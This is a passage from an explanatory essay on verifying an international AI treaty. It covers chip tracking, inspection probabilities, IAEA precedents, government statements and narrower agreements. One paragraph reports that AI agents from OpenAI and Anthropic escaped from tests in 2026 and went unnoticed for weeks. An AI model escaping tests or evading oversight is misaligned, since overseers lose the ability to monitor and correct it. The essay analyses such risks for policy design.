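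These are small numbers compared with the world's stock. As a made-up example, suppose there are 10 million such chips and inspectors find 99% of them. Someone who connected the missing 100,000 could reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours and 10²⁶ in just over three weeks. A single site with that many chips would use over 100 megawatts and be hard to hide from satellites, but a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find.

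| Question | Main methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales and customs records, satellite images, electricity use, inspections | Chips sold before the treaty |
| What are they doing? | On-site inspectors, sealed cameras, measurements of power and data traffic, repeating some of the declared work | Needs access to sensitive sites |
| Is anyone doing banned research? | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Leaves little physical evidence |

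In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues considered customs and financial intelligence the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing and then inspections. They put devices built into chips last, because these needed more research and owners might have to modify or replace chips already in use. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website goes further by requiring the owner to switch off a group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing.

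That draft would also allow 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If one of 200 suspicious sites held a secret project, 20 random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40 sites, the chance would rise to 50%. The inspectors would therefore depend heavily on tips from rival governments, and those tips might be mistaken or self-serving.

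Counting chips also reveals little about what an AI agent does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not know for weeks that their agents had escaped from tests. An inspector who had confirmed every chip and every declared training run could have missed this too. A treaty concerned with loss of control would also need incident reports and records of agents' actions.

### How nuclear findings reach governments

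The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates the technical finding from the political one. Inspectors report to the director-general, who takes the matter to a board of 35 governments. The board decides by vote whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the UN, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

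| Case | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | The Security Council asked it to comply, without sanctions |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | The Council imposed sanctions that December |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | The Council took no action |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July |

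The North Korean case shows that inspectors can detect undeclared nuclear activity with little access. In 1992 they analysed samples and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The American government supplied satellite images of two more sites, but North Korea refused the inspectors' request to see them. The inspectors' finding did not stop the programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members do not recognise its withdrawal. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

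An AI treaty could copy the way the International Atomic Energy Agency puts a disputed finding to a vote instead of letting one objection block it. Referring cases to the Security Council would work much less well, because the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have vetoes there. The Council can also be slow. It took ten months to sanction Iran after the 2006 referral, and the case had been public since 2002.

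The most realistic penalty against either of those powers is that the other stops complying. The treaty could free the other members from the limit if the violator does not correct a confirmed violation within a short period. This makes cheating less attractive, because a secret project gains little if its discovery restarts the race. But a mistaken finding could then destroy the treaty.

If violations were rare, inspections would often flag innocent sites. Suppose one of 100 suspicious sites hides a banned training run, and an inspection method flags 90% of violators but also 5% of innocent sites. It would flag about six sites, each with only a 15% chance of being guilty. If a second team checked those sites with an equally good but independent method, a site flagged by both teams would have a 77% chance of being guilty. Treaty members should require the second check before they punish anyone.

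### Where governments and companies stand

Leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026. It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, which is much weaker than a pause, but many governments could accept that commitment.

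Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China have about 90% of the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers, so the signatories together have less than a tenth.

At the Security Council on 23 September, the heads of the companies were more willing to discuss limits than their home government had been. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face worried more that only a few companies and countries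 would have powerful AI. He wanted wider use of open-source tools, which would be hard to combine with a strict limit on training.

France moved closer to the September group in November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories promised a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Google and Meta were not among the signatories that day. Shared results would make a later treaty easier to apply, but the declaration does not legally bind the companies or give anyone the right to inspect them. Self-regulation by American companies has the same weakness,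 because a rival government cannot check whether they keep their promises.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the most ambitious timetable. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

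The G20 group of large economies may be a better place to negotiate. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country holds the G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. The six major powers missing from the September statement all belong to the G20, and a deal among them would cover nearly all frontier development. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement as easily as it could at the UN.

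The United States and China have mostly been gathering their own partners. Tanner and colleagues report that in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI that favoured growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement at a conference in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. These groups are not closed blocs. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in June and also signed the September statement. The best public sign of direct contact between the two powers is still Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark in May about a protocol to keep advanced models from terrorists. Such a protocol would restrict third parties, whereas a treaty would also have to restrict the two governments.

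### The main objections

Rivalry is the most immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. The argument for a treaty is that it would stop both countries at once, which neither can do alone. This is a good reason for verification, but it does not show that either government wants a deal. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough to halt development. A shared assessment could help if both sides believed it, and it would require American and Chinese experts to work from the same test records.

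Even good inspections cannot stop a state that breaks the rules openly. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website allows members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A member could act on "credible evidence" without the council's approval. This is the most dangerous part of the proposal, because one government could start a war based on its own assessment, and a nuclear-armed state might treat an attack on its data centres like any other attack. Deterrence may require some threat of force, but a treaty should not let the state that wants to attack decide whether the evidence is good enough.

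A treaty would also delay better models that could help doctors, scientists and people defending computers, and the losses from that delay would grow every year. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can reasonably reject that tradeoff. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cause less delay because it stops only models that fail an assessment, but it gives less protection if the assessors miss a danger.

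Companies and governments would try to capture the assessors. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not the danger has fallen. Others may try to keep a limit in place after it has become unnecessary. Publishing dissents, assigning testers at random and barring assessors from industry jobs for a few years would help with both problems.

Finally, a treaty could concentrate power in the states that run it. Under the draft with two vetoes, the United States and China could invite other countries to debate but would make the decisions themselves. Inspectors would also track chips and interview researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse that information. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near,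 but it does not justify excluding all other countries from the council. Elected members without vetoes could approve inspections and read the evidence, while the two powers kept their vetoes over the limits.

### Narrower agreements

Governments could start with a narrower agreement, such as the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed global compact, which covers only four extreme risks, including cyber escalation and loss of control. According to the GCSP piece, the compact would apply to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. The group wants governments to review this threshold as algorithms improve. Developers would test the models before release and report serious incidents, but the group rejects central global regulation.

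That threshold is at least 100 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years developers could use 10²⁴ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Without updates, the compact would then miss models as capable as the first ones it covered. It is still easier to accept because it requires tests and reports, which some countries already mandate, and does not ban any training.

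Another option is to ban particular uses or abilities. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) describes a call by more than 200 prominent figures for governments to agree on such limits, or "red lines", by the end of 2026. With the deadline weeks away, governments had not done so. A red line is easy to explain but needs a test that shows when someone has crossed it. For instance, an investigator could check compliance with "no agent may enter another organisation's systems without permission", but "no loss of control" is too vague to check.

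Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would probably attract the most signatures, because 189 states have already renounced those weapons, but it would also be one of the hardest to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and counting chips would not help, since a weapons programme could run an existing model on a few machines. Governments could instead promise to have independent testers check every new frontier model for biological uplift before release, and to share the results confidentially with the other members. Inspectors can verify that these tests took place even if they cannot monitor secret laboratories.

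Under a framework convention, members would first agree on goals, reporting and a regular assessment, and then negotiate binding protocols on particular risks. Scholefield and colleagues warn that such a convention could be too broad, and cite advice to list the planned protocols and their deadlines at the outset. For AI, the first protocol could cover incident reports and shared tests, the second could require a meeting when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the third could set the conditions for a pause. Governments could use evidence gathered under the first two while negotiating the third.
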